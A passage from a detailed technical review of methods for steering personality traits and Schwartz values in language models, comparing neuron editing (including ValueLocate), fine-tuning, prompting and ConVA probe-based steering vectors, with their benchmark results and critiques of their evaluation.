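| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.86 | 8.84 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.87 | 8.20 | 9.68 | 9.72 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.42 | 8.90 | 9.54 | 7.18 |
| Average trait score | 9.43 | 9.61 | 8.20 | 9.43 | 8.39 |
| Average variance | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.10 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
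| Average fluency (maximum 10) | 9.86 | 9.84 | 8.87 | 9.92 | 9.94 |

Neuron editing scored close to fine-tuning on average, and would have scored slightly higher without openness. On openness, the trait closest to values, it scored 1.16 points less than fine-tuning and also did worse than the detailed prompt. Its best result was for neuroticism, the trait least related to values. Its answers were as consistent as those from fine-tuning and varied less than those from either prompt.

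The gap of 0.18 between the two averages is probably too small to mean much, because the simple prompt's average rose from 8.39 to 8.69 when Zheng and colleagues repeated the prompt conditions. Its openness score rose from 6.31 to 7.42. The edited model's fluency is high partly because the researchers set γ to the strength with the highest trait score among those that kept fluency at the level of the prompts.

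Human judges saw even less difference between the leading methods. Five people ranked the answers to 200 questions, giving lower ranks to those that expressed the trait better. Neuron editing had an average rank of 2.27, the detailed prompt 2.32, fine-tuning 2.37 and the simple prompt 2.79. The judges did not rank the steering vector. Any two judges agreed on 65 to 87% of pairwise comparisons, against about 50% by chance. They preferred neuron editing to fine-tuning for neuroticism (1.85 against 2.60) and fine-tuning to neuron editing for openness (2.12 against 2.48), which matches ChatGPT's scores.

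Deng and colleagues also compared neuron editing with prompts in three other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, neuron editing beat both prompts on every trait. It also had the higher average in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but one of the prompts beat it on two traits in Mistral and three in Gemma. They tested fine-tuning and the steering vector only in Llama.

An earlier version of the paper included another comparison with fine-tuning, in which the model had to answer a questionnaire as each of 300 real people had. The average errors, summed over the five traits, were 3.50 for neuron editing and 7.45 for DPO. But the researchers set the neuron edits using each person's scores on a shorter form of the questionnaire, which already provided much of the information needed.

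Editing neurons saved a modest amount of time compared with fine-tuning. On one GPU, the neuron search took 0.11 seconds per question and LoRA training took 0.26, or about 66 and 156 minutes for 36,000 questions. Generating an answer took 0.09 seconds with the edit and 0.08 with the fine-tuned model or a prompt. Prompts need no search or training.

### Prompts, data and the judge

The edit's average equals that of the detailed prompt, possibly because the researchers find the neurons by prompting the model to act out each pole. The edit therefore recreates part of what such a prompt does inside the model, and it may have little to do with the personality the model shows when no prompt asks for one. Han and colleagues found that prompted and unprompted values have partly different internal causes, which makes this a real possibility. The test involved role-play even when the prompt described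 no personality, because the prompt still told the model to imagine being a real person and to write from its authentic thoughts and emotions.

Editing neurons produces steadier trait expression than prompting, and the experimenter can set the strength of the edit as a number. Deng and colleagues also argue that editing combines traits better. In one example, a model with both extraversion and neuroticism neurons raised expresses excitement about meeting an influential stranger and worry about saying something stupid. They support this claim with selected examples and give no scores for combinations.

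The large search set seems unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues' own method used 1,000 pairs of prompts per trait and averaged 9.11 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. It kept only neurons whose average activation differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations between the poles and whose raw difference was in the top 0.5%. The second condition was much more selective. In layer 12, between 21 and 40% of neurons met the first condition, depending on the trait, so a neuron can evidently respond to a personality description without being specific to personality.

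The steering vector's low score in the original comparison reflects the early method used to build it rather than a limit of steering. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors from five pairs of opposite system prompts and twenty questions per trait pole, averaged over whole responses, and chose the most effective layer. These vectors scored 9.60 on the same benchmark, level with fine-tuning and above neuron editing, though with a higher variance (0.74) than neuron editing.

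Language models gave all these scores. In Deng and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote the personality descriptions and the search questions, and then graded the answers. Such a judge could reward answers that exaggerate a trait, and scores above 9 leave little room to tell good methods apart. The human rankings give some support for the order of the methods, but they too measure only how visibly an answer expresses the trait.

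### Effects on general ability

Deng and colleagues tested the edited model on GSM8K (mathematics problems), IFEval (which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a length limit), and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). The table shows the change in percentage points for each edit. The last column gives Zheng and colleagues' results when they re-ran the method with γ at 1.4.

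| Edit towards | GSM8K | IFEval (strict) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K, re-run by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (accuracy, %) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| High openness | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.2 | −17.6 |
| Low openness | −4.1 | +0.1 | −1.2 | −66.0 |
| High conscientiousness | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −5.2 |
| Low conscientiousness | −1.9 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −29.3 |
| High extraversion | −1.2 | −5.2 | −0.8 | −14.6 |
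| Low extraversion | −3.4 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −60.3 |
| High agreeableness | −1.1 | −3.7 | −0.5 | −15.1 |
| Low agreeableness | −3.2 | −4.7 | −2.5 | −33.2 |
| High neuroticism | −2.4 | −4.7 | −7.0 | −27.6 |
| Low neuroticism | −0.5 | −2.6 | −0.7 | −15.1 |

In the original results, the average loss is about 2 points, and high conscientiousness slightly improves all three scores. In the re-run, which used the same model and the same stated strength, the average loss on GSM8K was 28 points. The two studies still nearly agree on which edits do the most harm. In both, low openness, low extraversion and low agreeableness are the worst three, in that order, and high conscientiousness is the least harmful.

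This pattern would make sense if the re-run applied a stronger edit in practice. For openness it probably did, since Deng and colleagues' plot of possible strengths for that trait runs only from 0.4 to 0.9. For extraversion their plot includes 1.4, so the drop of 60 points remains unexplained. Differences in how the two teams prompted the model or extracted its answers could also have contributed. Zheng and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but their result is still a reason not to treat the small losses reported in the original as settled. They found much smaller effects on two question-answering benchmarks, where exact-match scores fell by an average of 5 to 6 points on TriviaQA and at most 1.5 on HotpotQA.

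### Losses from the trait and losses from damage

Deng and colleagues attribute some of these changes to the personalities themselves. When they read the answers, they found that the conscientious model explained its reasons in detail, while the neurotic model sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations, which made its answers less accurate. This kind of loss is trait-driven, meaning that the model could still solve the problem but behaves like someone who would do it badly. A loss is damage-driven when an edit disrupts neurons that the model also needs for arithmetic or recall, whatever personality results. Only damage-driven losses count against neuron editing in particular, because any method that produced the same trait would also cause the trait-driven loss.

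One test would be to produce the same trait to the same degree with a prompt and see whether accuracy falls as much. Deng and colleagues did not run the three benchmarks with prompts, the fine-tuned model or the steering vector, so their table can't show whether neuron editing preserves ability better than the alternatives. It is at least plausible that the trait itself affects accuracy, since *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts alone changed accuracy on MMLU and other benchmarks.

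Comparing the two poles of each trait gives a partial answer. If a loss came only from the trait, we might expect the opposite pole to raise the score. Conscientiousness follows this pattern on all three benchmarks. But in 11 of the 15 pairs of poles in the original results, both edits lowered the score, which suggests that editing generally hurts performance regardless of the trait. It could also mean that the model does best on tests with its usual, moderate personality. Neuroticism on CommonsenseQA looks more like a trait effect, because the score fell by 7.0 points at the high pole and 0.7 at the low pole, even though both edits alter the same neurons.

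The re-run is harder to explain by personality, because accuracy on GSM8K fell to about 9% under low openness, and a practical, conventional person can still do school arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of neurons edited. Their smaller edit, of about 1,400 neurons, lost an average of 10 points at the high poles and 5 at the low poles, compared with 16 and 41 for the method of Deng and colleagues. However, they measured these losses at a strength where their trait score was only 8.02. Their main reported score of 9.11 required stronger edits for most poles, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from editing fewer neurons and how much from using a weaker edit.

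*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for trait-driven effects. This team, which is different from the Chen and colleagues who studied safety neurons, applied the same method to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran six benchmarks. In 14 of 19 comparisons, the better-scoring pole was the one that research on humans would predict, such as high openness or low neuroticism. However, the paper's figures for individual traits do not add up to this total, and damage to the model could produce the same pattern. An instruction-tuned model is already fairly open, conscientious and calm, so pushing it towards the opposite poles takes it further from its normal state and could do more harm for reasons unrelated to personality.

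Their benchmark results are also mixed. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, all ten edits lowered accuracy in all four models. The edit for low extraversion lowered it most, by an average of 39.5 points. On IFEval, all ten edits raised the average score, by 11 to 15 points, whereas Deng and colleagues found that eight of the ten lowered it. The unedited Llama model scored 39.9% on IFEval in this study, compared with 75.8% in Deng and colleagues' study, and the best edit raised it to 62.5%. The gains may therefore come from a test set-up in which the unedited model did unusually badly.

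Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effects on reasoning and mathematics were largest at 7 billion and shrank nearly to the level of noise at 14 billion, while the effects on instruction-following persisted. Most of the evidence on how personality edits impair a model's abilities comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, close to the size at which the losses in reasoning and mathematics peaked.

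## Finding value neurons by contrasting opposite values

*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ValueLocate, which looks for value neurons by adapting the contrast that Deng and colleagues used to find personality neurons. The method uses Schwartz's theory and looks for neurons behind its four higher-order groups, such as conservation, rather than the ten values within them. Su, Zhang and colleagues tested their edits in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

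### Descriptions of a value and its reverse

The search needs pairs of prompts that differ in the value they express and in as little else as possible. Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to create source material for these prompts, a dataset called ValueInsight with 640 second-person descriptions of people, 80 for each group and 80 for its reverse. They told GPT-4o to write at least 50 words and to avoid the group's name and keywords. Leaving out these words makes it harder for a neuron to stand out just by responding to a word such as "tradition".

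The dataset also has 15,000 questions, about 300 for each narrow value, such as politeness or wealth, in the groups. Each question combines one narrow value with an everyday topic, such as family or the environment, in a dilemma of at least 100 words. It then asks what the model thinks or would do. GPT-4o revised the questions to remove judgemental or emotionally loaded phrasing.

ValueInsight describes the reverse of a value group using antonyms of the group's keywords, so "reversed conservation" differs from openness to change, the group opposite conservation on Schwartz's circle. Conservation's keywords include honouring one's parents, cleanliness and health, and the antonyms of such words are often faults. Contrasting a group with its reverse may therefore partly find neurons that distinguish good character from bad. If it does, the four groups should share many neurons, but Su and colleagues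 do not report the overlap.

### From activation counts to an edit

The model receives a description and a question, with instructions to "forget who you are and fully immerse yourself in the value described". The search then has three steps:

1. For each prompt, add up the neuron's activation over all tokens. The neuron counts as active if the sum is above zero.
2. Compute p⁺, the share of prompts with the target description in which the neuron is active, and p⁻, the same share for the reversed description.
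3. Take the difference δ = p⁺ − p⁻. A neuron with δ of at least 0.03 counts as supporting the value, and one with δ of −0.03 or less as opposing it.

To push the model towards the value, the edit changes each activation m as follows:

m′ = min(0, m) if δ ≤ −0.03

m′ = m if −0.03 < δ < 0.03

m′ = m × (1 + γδ) if δ ≥ 0.03

The scaling factor γ is 2 in the main experiments. To push the model away from the value, the method silences the supporting neurons and amplifies the opposing ones.

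Suppose a neuron has activations of −0.2, −0.1, 0.9, −0.2 and −0.1 on a five-token prompt. Their sum is 0.3, so the neuron counts as active in this prompt even though only one activation is positive. If it is active in 62% of the prompts that describe conservation and 54% of those that describe the opposite value, δ is 0.08 and the neuron supports conservation. To steer the model toward conservation, the edit multiplies the neuron's activation by 1 + 2 × 0.08 = 1.16, so an activation of 1.5 becomes 1.74. To steer the model toward the opposite value, the edit reduces the same activation from 1.5 to 0, a change about six times as large.

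Amplification thus changes activations much less than silencing does. The activation of a neuron at the threshold rises by only 6%, whereas Han and colleagues multiplied activations by 7. The 6% figure assumes that δ is a fraction, as the threshold of 0.03 implies. If the code used percentage points, the multiplier at the threshold would also be 7. Silencing the opposing neurons may account for much of the effect, but Su and colleagues did not test silencing and amplification separately. Amplification does contribute, since raising γ strengthened the effect in both directions.

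### What the search can pick up or miss

Deng and colleagues counted activations while the model wrote its answer. ValueLocate's formulas instead use activations on the description and question, so a neuron can qualify by reacting to the description even if it doesn't help produce the answer. With only 80 descriptions for each pole, incidental themes could affect which neurons are selected. If a neuron responds to mentions of farming, and farming comes up in ten descriptions of conservation and six of its opposite, δ is 10/80 − 6/80 = 0.05, enough to pass the threshold.

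Every search prompt asks the model to play a character, so the method finds neurons behind the values the model is prompted to express. Different neurons may be behind the values it shows unprompted.

The search can also miss relevant neurons because it ignores how strongly a neuron is active. A neuron whose activations add up to 50 under one description and 5 under its reverse counts as active both times, so its δ is zero. Research on language-specific neurons suggests that this problem can be serious. Earlier methods for finding them also counted how often a neuron's output was positive, and the English neurons they found in Llama 3.1 8B had no measurable effect on English text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compared the full range of activations, including negative ones, and overwriting the English neurons it found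 made the model much worse at predicting English. In *CRANE* (2026), language neurons chosen by activation frequency scored close to zero on a measure of whether switching them off harms performance in the target language more than in others.

It is also unclear what "activation" means in these experiments. Su and colleagues write their formulas for a standard feed-forward layer, but all four of their models have gated layers, where a neuron's activation is the gate output multiplied by a second value. If they used only the gate output, as Deng and colleagues did, amplifying it would still scale the neuron's whole contribution by the same factor. But both groups' searches would then ignore the sign of the second value.

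### Comparing one value with other values

Another way to search is to compare a value with other values instead of with its own reverse. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, did this for twelve Chinese social values, including patriotism, equality and the rule of law. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model read dilemmas with two possible actions and an argument for the action that upholds the value. For each neuron, the researchers computed the share of tokens on which it was active under each value, rescaled the twelve shares so that they add up to 1, and took their entropy:

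H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + q₁₂ log q₁₂)

Entropy ranges from zero, for a neuron that is active for only one value, to log 12 (about 2.48), for a neuron that is equally active for all twelve. The researchers selected the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy for English text, and the lowest 2% for Chinese.

The two searches tend to make opposite mistakes. The entropy search could select a neuron that responds to the topic of tradition, whether the text praises it or mocks it, because the neuron would have low entropy even though its δ would be near zero. ValueLocate could select a neuron that responds to virtuous behaviour in general for several groups, even though its entropy would be high. Combining the two criteria would exclude both kinds of neuron.

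Su and colleagues argue that only deactivating value neurons would be meaningless, so they also amplify some. Hu and colleagues did deactivate them, and the models' stated support for value-aligned actions fell. Of the twelve values, the one whose neurons they switched off was usually among the four that lost the most support. That is a fairly lenient test, since a value would land in the top four by chance a third of the time. The neurons for justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily, and switching off either set affected both values.

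Hu and colleagues also tested whether it is better to record activations while a model reads or while it writes. In Llama 3 8B with Chinese text, switching off the neurons found during reading reduced support more than switching off those found during writing. This is some evidence for ValueLocate's choice to record during reading, but only the reading text included the argument for the value, which could explain the difference.

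### Few neurons, mostly in the middle layers

In Llama 3.1 8B, ValueLocate selected fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, or at most 57 per layer and about 1,800 in the whole model. For all four groups, most were in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 32. The other three models also had few value neurons in each layer, with similar distributions across the groups.

The personality method altered more than twenty times as many neurons in a model of the same size, even though its threshold was stricter. Values might depend on fewer neurons than personality traits do, but the counting rule could also produce this gap. Adding up activations over a prompt of 150 words or more smooths out differences between tokens, so many neurons will have a positive sum for nearly every prompt or for almost none, and their δ will be close to zero whatever the description. The 0.4% figure therefore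 depends on this search and threshold, and doesn't show that the other 99.6% of neurons have nothing to do with values.

### Scores against other ways of finding neurons

Su and colleagues compared their neurons with those from three existing methods, none of them designed for values:

- LPIP ranks neurons by how much they raise the log probability of the model's prediction.
- QRNCA turns open questions into multiple-choice ones and uses integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to the right answer. It then gives less weight to neurons that recur across unrelated questions.
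- CGVST looks at how gradients vary at special tokens, such as those that separate parts of a prompt.

After the edit, each model answered 100 questions per group without a value description. A judge model rated how strongly each answer expressed the group's values, from 1 to 5. The scoring method, G-Eval, weights each possible rating by the probability the judge assigns to it. Su and colleagues averaged ten runs. The table shows the mean over the four groups. The best method has the highest score when raising a value and the lowest when lowering it.

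| Model | Direction of edit | ValueLocate | CGVST | QRNCA | LPIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raise | 4.38 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lower | 1.89 | 2.05 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Raise | 4.44 | 4.34 | 4.24 | 4.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Lower | 2.06 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 2.35 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Raise | 4.45 | 4.16 | 4.06 | 3.98 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Lower | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
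| Gemma 2 9B | Raise | 4.49 | 4.30 | 4.16 | 4.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Lower | 2.08 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.37 |

ValueLocate had the best average in every row. In Llama 3.1 8B, its two edits for each value produced scores of 2.21 and 4.68 for openness to change, and 1.20 and 4.08 for self-enhancement. The published tables don't include scores for the unedited models, so they show the gap between the two edited scores but not how far each edit moved the model from its normal behaviour.

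Editing the neurons found by the other methods still produced 73 to 92% of ValueLocate's gap between raising and lowering a value, depending on the model and method. This fits Eswar and colleagues' finding that very different sets of neurons can produce refusal. ValueLocate's advantage is hard to attribute to better neurons alone, because the ValueLocate paper doesn't state how many neurons each of the other methods selected or explain how the edit, whose strength depends on δ, was applied to them.

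ValueLocate was best in 28 of the 32 comparisons behind the table and tied in one. CGVST was best in the other three. Su and colleagues attribute CGVST's better results to hedonism, which their version of the theory places in both openness to change and self-enhancement. That could explain the two cases that concern self-enhancement. The third case, in Qwen2 0.5B, concerns self-transcendence, which does not include hedonism.

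The paper repeats the tests on PVQ40, a questionnaire of 40 short portraits of people, and on ValueBench, a collection of 44 psychological inventories. The ranking of the methods hardly changes. However, for edits that raise a value, all 64 PVQ40 scores are 0.12 to 0.15 below the matching ValueInsight scores, and all the ValueBench scores are 0.05 to 0.08 below them. Gaps this regular across four models and four methods are surprising when the questions differ so much in content, and the paper doesn't explain them. The additional tests are therefore weaker confirmation than three separate datasets would normally provide.

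Su and colleagues compared only ways of finding neurons. They did not test fine-tuning or a steering vector, so their scores can't show whether editing neurons is better than either. They also report only the score for the group of values they edited, so it is unclear whether raising self-enhancement also raised openness to change.

### Random neurons as a control

Su and colleagues then edited only 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of the value neurons for each group. The score rose steadily with the number of neurons edited, while editing the same number of random neurons had no substantial effect. Editing random neurons also had little effect when the researchers varied γ in either direction. These results are causal evidence that the selected neurons affect how strongly a model's answers express a value.

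The paper doesn't say which multipliers it applied to the random neurons, and the strength of the evidence depends on this. A random neuron usually has a δ close to zero. If the edit used each random neuron's own δ, a neuron with a δ of 0.005 would have its activation multiplied by only 1.01, so the control would be almost guaranteed to show no effect. A fair control would give random neurons the same multipliers as the value neurons. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing every chosen neuron by the same proportion. In their test, editing random neurons left scores close to those of the unedited model.

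It also matters which layers the random neurons come from, because value neurons cluster in the middle layers, where any edit might have more influence on the answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends taking random neurons from the same layers in the same numbers, and checking whether the search finds the same neurons on resampled data. Su and colleagues describe their control only as an equal number of randomly selected neurons, and report no resampling test.

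### Value scores against text quality

A lower threshold selects more neurons, which raises the value score but makes the writing worse. Su and colleagues tried a range of thresholds in Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o rate the quality of the text from 1 to 5. They chose 0.03 because text quality levelled off there while the value score was still fairly high. The pattern was similar for all four groups.

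GPT-4o rated only clarity, fluency and correct language, and was told to ignore accuracy. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate factual accuracy or logical reasoning, and they ran no benchmark such as MMLU. Fluency is a poor substitute for such a test. The personality method produced fluent answers, but Zheng and colleagues found large losses in mathematics when they re-ran it.

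## Steering a value with one vector across the whole layer

A simpler alternative to neuron editing is to add one dense vector to the residual stream. The strongest case for steering values this way comes from Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. Their method, ConVA, covers Schwartz's ten values. Like CAA, it adds a vector at each token, but it takes the vector from a linear probe trained on closely matched texts, calculates the steering strength separately for each token, and adds nothing when the prompt is unrelated to the value.

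### Matched training texts

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be the intended value. Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote security and 100 that resist it, and compared the 25 most frequent words in each set. Only three words appeared in both lists. "Online", "digital" and "financial" were frequent only in the positive set, because GPT-4o had often written about digital security. A probe trained on these sentences could separate the two sets by detecting talk about computers, and steering along its direction would then push the model toward that topic rather than toward safety in Schwartz's sense.

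ConVA therefore uses paired texts. GPT-4o wrote 25 positive texts from each of four prompts, which combined first or third person with statements or questions. It then rewrote each text so that the character acts against the value, keeping the situation, grammar and sentence structure as close to the original as possible. The rewritten text also had to justify the character's behaviour. This makes it harder for the probe to learn the difference between good and bad character, which is a risk with ValueLocate's reversed descriptions. In the new security set, the two halves shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, including "financial" and "policies". The words that differed were closer to the value itself, such as "safe" in one half and "unpredictability" in the other. Three people checked 200 texts across the ten values and judged 95 to 99% of them suitable.

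In Llama 2 7B Chat, the matched pairs gave better control than the first dataset. A hundred pairs per value were enough for every value tested, but some values needed nearly all of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, dropping a fifth of the data made no difference to control of hedonism or stimulation but reduced control of achievement and power by about 13 to 40%.

Jin and colleagues also looked up the tokens that each direction promotes in Llama 3 8B. The achievement direction promotes "perseverance" and the benevolence direction promotes "volunteers". The security direction promotes "diligence" and "security", but also "installing" and "/security". These last two look like fragments of text about software, so the direction may still include some of the digital sense of "security" despite the matching. This check used layer 31, a layer near the end of the model that ConVA does not steer.

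### The smallest push that satisfies the probe

At each layer, the probe estimates the probability that the stream h expresses the value as P = σ(s), where s = w · h + b is the probe's score. ConVA's value direction is v = w/‖w‖, the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The experimenter sets a target probability P₀, and the method finds the smallest push ε along v that reaches it:

minimise |ε| subject to σ(w · (h + εv) + b) ≥ P₀

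The push raises the score by ε(w · v). Since v is w divided by its own length, w · v = ‖w‖, and the new score is s + ε‖w‖. The function σ always increases, and it equals P₀ when its input is log[P₀/(1 − P₀)], using natural logarithms. The condition therefore becomes

s + ε‖w‖ ≥ log[P₀/(1 − P₀)]

If the current score is too low, the smallest sufficient push is the one that makes the two sides equal:

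ε = (log[P₀/(1 − P₀)] − s) / ‖w‖

If the probability is already P₀ or higher, ε is zero.

Suppose the probe's weight vector w has length 5 and a token's current score is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27% for the value. Reaching a target probability of 90% requires a score of log 9 = 2.20, so the push has length (2.20 + 1)/5 = 0.64. A token with a score of +1 needs a push of only 0.24, and one with a score of 3 needs none. Moving along w reaches the target with the shortest push, because a shift δ raises the score by w · δ, which is largest for a given length when δ points along w.

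The push therefore depends on context, unlike a CAA vector. But it is the smallest push only for one probe at one layer. ConVA repeats the calculation at every token position and at many layers in turn, so the total change isn't guaranteed to be the smallest that would alter the answer. Jin and colleagues set the target heuristically for each model and value. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it ranged from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security. In the example, those two targets would require pushes of 0.60 and 0.93.

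ConVA steers only the layers where the probe classifies more than 90% of test texts correctly. It does not steer the last five layers, because doing so made the text less fluent. Jin and colleagues assume, without testing it, that by these layers the model has finished processing the value and is arranging the output words, so extra emphasis on the value interferes with this. Steering several layers worked consistently better than steering one.

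### The gate and general ability

A model steered towards tradition should still answer a question about astronomy normally. ConVA therefore runs a separate classifier on each prompt to get a confidence g(x) that the prompt involves the target value, and steers only if g(x) exceeds a threshold g₀. It then uses the formula for ε to determine whether to steer at each token, and how strongly.

Jin and colleagues tested the gate on four MMLU subjects they considered unrelated to the ten values: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics. The unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat scored 0.476. It scored 0.272 with steering and no gate, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, and 0.455 with steering and the gate. If steering lowers accuracy about equally on all these questions, the gate allowed steering on roughly one in ten of them.

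The ungated score indicates how much the push can damage the model's performance, and the gate only limits which prompts receive the push. When a prompt does involve the value, the push alters the model's residual stream at most layers, and Jin and colleagues did not measure the model's knowledge or reasoning on such prompts. The damage may depend heavily on the model and settings, since Yang and colleagues later ran ConVA without its gate and found only small losses on MMLU.

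The gate also depends on a fairly weak classifier. ConVA uses a value detector by Schroter, Dementieva and Groh (2023), described in *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4*. Their system won a competition to identify the values behind written arguments. It achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed labels and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.56 over 20 value categories, scoring 0.76 on personal security but only 0.32 on stimulation and 0.25 on hedonism. On newspaper arguments about COVID-19, its overall score fell to 0.25. Jin and colleagues set very low thresholds for the values that the detector handles worst, 0.02 for stimulation and 0.007 for hedonism, against 0.6 for achievement. A low threshold makes the gate less likely to miss relevant prompts but more likely to steer irrelevant ones.

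*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) builds on two gating methods, CAST and DSAS, which determine at each token whether, or how strongly, to steer. GAPS also selects which coordinates of the residual stream to steer. (The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they are not units of the feed-forward layer.) A coordinate receives its part of the steering vector only if its activation differs reliably between examples of the unwanted behaviour and other examples, and its current activation is more typical of the unwanted behaviour.

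In Gemma 3 4B, with a limit on the loss of general ability, DSAS alone lowered the share of toxic completions from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS lowered it to 0.48%. Adding GAPS to CAST lowered toxicity from 3.70% to 2.14%, while the average probability of the right answer on MMLU stayed at 0.57. Much of a dense steering vector against toxicity therefore seems unnecessary. This supports sparser interventions in general, though the experiments covered toxicity and the removal of topics such as football, not values.

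### Control success and fluency

ConVA's main test has 100 open-ended questions for each value. Each question describes a choice in which one option favours the value, such as whether to take a stressful job with a high salary or an easier one with more free time. GPT-4o receives the value's definition, the question and the model's answer, and judges, yes or no, whether the answer leans towards prioritising the value. The control success rate is the share of yes judgements. The fluency rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o judges free of obvious grammatical problems.

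An answer that lists the pros and cons of both options should count as a failure, and the unsteered model's published answers are of this kind. A higher control success rate can therefore mean either that the model has stopped being neutral or that it has changed sides. GPT-4o is instructed to ignore correctness and completeness when it judges fluency, so a false or badly reasoned answer can still count as fluent. The measure does catch misspellings, such as "holays" for "holidays", which CAA produced in one example.

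In Llama 2 7B Chat, ConVA had the best control overall, with an average relative improvement of 29.6% across the ten values and a fluency rate of at least 97% for each. This improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 65%, or from 10% to 13%. The average gains were 40.8% in Mistral 7B and 98.5% in Vicuna 13B. In Llama 3 8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the average gains over the strongest alternative ranged from 13.8% to 41.2%, so the method also works in models much larger than those usually used in this research. Power was harder to control than the other values with every method tested.

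Three people also rated answers to 100 of the questions without steering by GPT-4o's verdicts. The table gives their average ratings.

| | Prompt | CAA | ConVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control success rate | 38% | 49% | 83% |
| Fluency rate | 99.7% | 85.7% | 99.7% |

The raters agreed closely with one another, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict on control in 94% of cases. The advantage over CAA is therefore not just an artifact of the automatic judge.

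The comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning are less convincing. The prompt consisted only of a statement that the model has a high level of the value, followed by a short definition. In the personality study by Deng and colleagues, a similar one-word prompt did much worse than a detailed description. For fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on an existing dataset built around Schwartz's theory, and the result averaged 70.3% below ConVA. ConVA's own training texts came from prompts written for this task, so the gap may come as much from the data as from the method. LoRA had matched or beaten neuron editing on most personality traits. ConVA certainly takes less computing to set up. Finding one direction took less than 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, while fine-tuning for one value took up to 10 hours on a data-centre GPU.

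ConVA also held up when prompts opposed the target value. Jin and colleagues told Llama 2 7B Chat to play someone who violates the value and then steered it towards that value. Control was no worse than with ConVA alone, and prompts in favour of the value raised it slightly. The formula for ε helps explain why hostile prompts did not weaken control. If such a prompt lowered the score in the earlier example from −1 to −6, the push would grow from 0.64 to 1.64 and the probe's output would still be 0.9. However, these prompts were simple role-play instructions, not designed to defeat the steering. Someone who knew about the gate could try to word a prompt so that the detector missed the value.

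### When opposite values point the same way

A push towards one value can also move the stream along the directions of others. Pushing by ε along the direction of value A changes the probe score for value B by

ε(w_B · v_A) = ε‖w_B‖ cos(v_A, v_B)

where the cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Take the push of 0.64 from the earlier example, and suppose B's probe also has a weight vector of length 5 and the cosine is 0.5. B's score rises by 1.6. If it started at −1, the probability that the probe gives to B rises from 27% to 65%, although nobody meant to change B.

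Schwartz's circle predicts positive cosines for neighbouring values and negative ones for opposites. Jin and colleagues compared the ten directions at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat and found part of this pattern. Values in the same higher-order group had similar directions, but so did some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. By the formula, steering the model towards security would then also raise the self-direction probe's score. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with that of humans.

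Another possible explanation is that all the directions share a component unrelated to any particular value. The prompts for the positive texts called for a satisfying conclusion in which the value leads to a good outcome, so an uplifting tone could be part of every direction. "Inspiring" is among the top tokens for both stimulation and universalism. A shared component can make two directions look similar even if they are otherwise opposite. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

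### Testing steering vectors against Schwartz's circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts this average before comparing directions. The researchers use 20 narrower values, splitting most of the original ten (security, for instance, becomes personal and societal security) and adding a few others, such as humility. Their dataset has 26,428 samples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and a value-neutral answer. Almost all come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with values. For each value, the researchers drew 200 samples and built a steering vector with each of seven methods.

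They then computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs of values and compared it with the cosine predicted from the circle. Neighbours on a circle of 20 values are 18° apart, so values k steps apart have a predicted cosine of cos(k × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured cosines. It also gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy on two-option questions where the correct answer expresses the steered value.

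| Method | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B Base | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B Instruct | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B Base | Gain, Qwen Base | Gain, Llama Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
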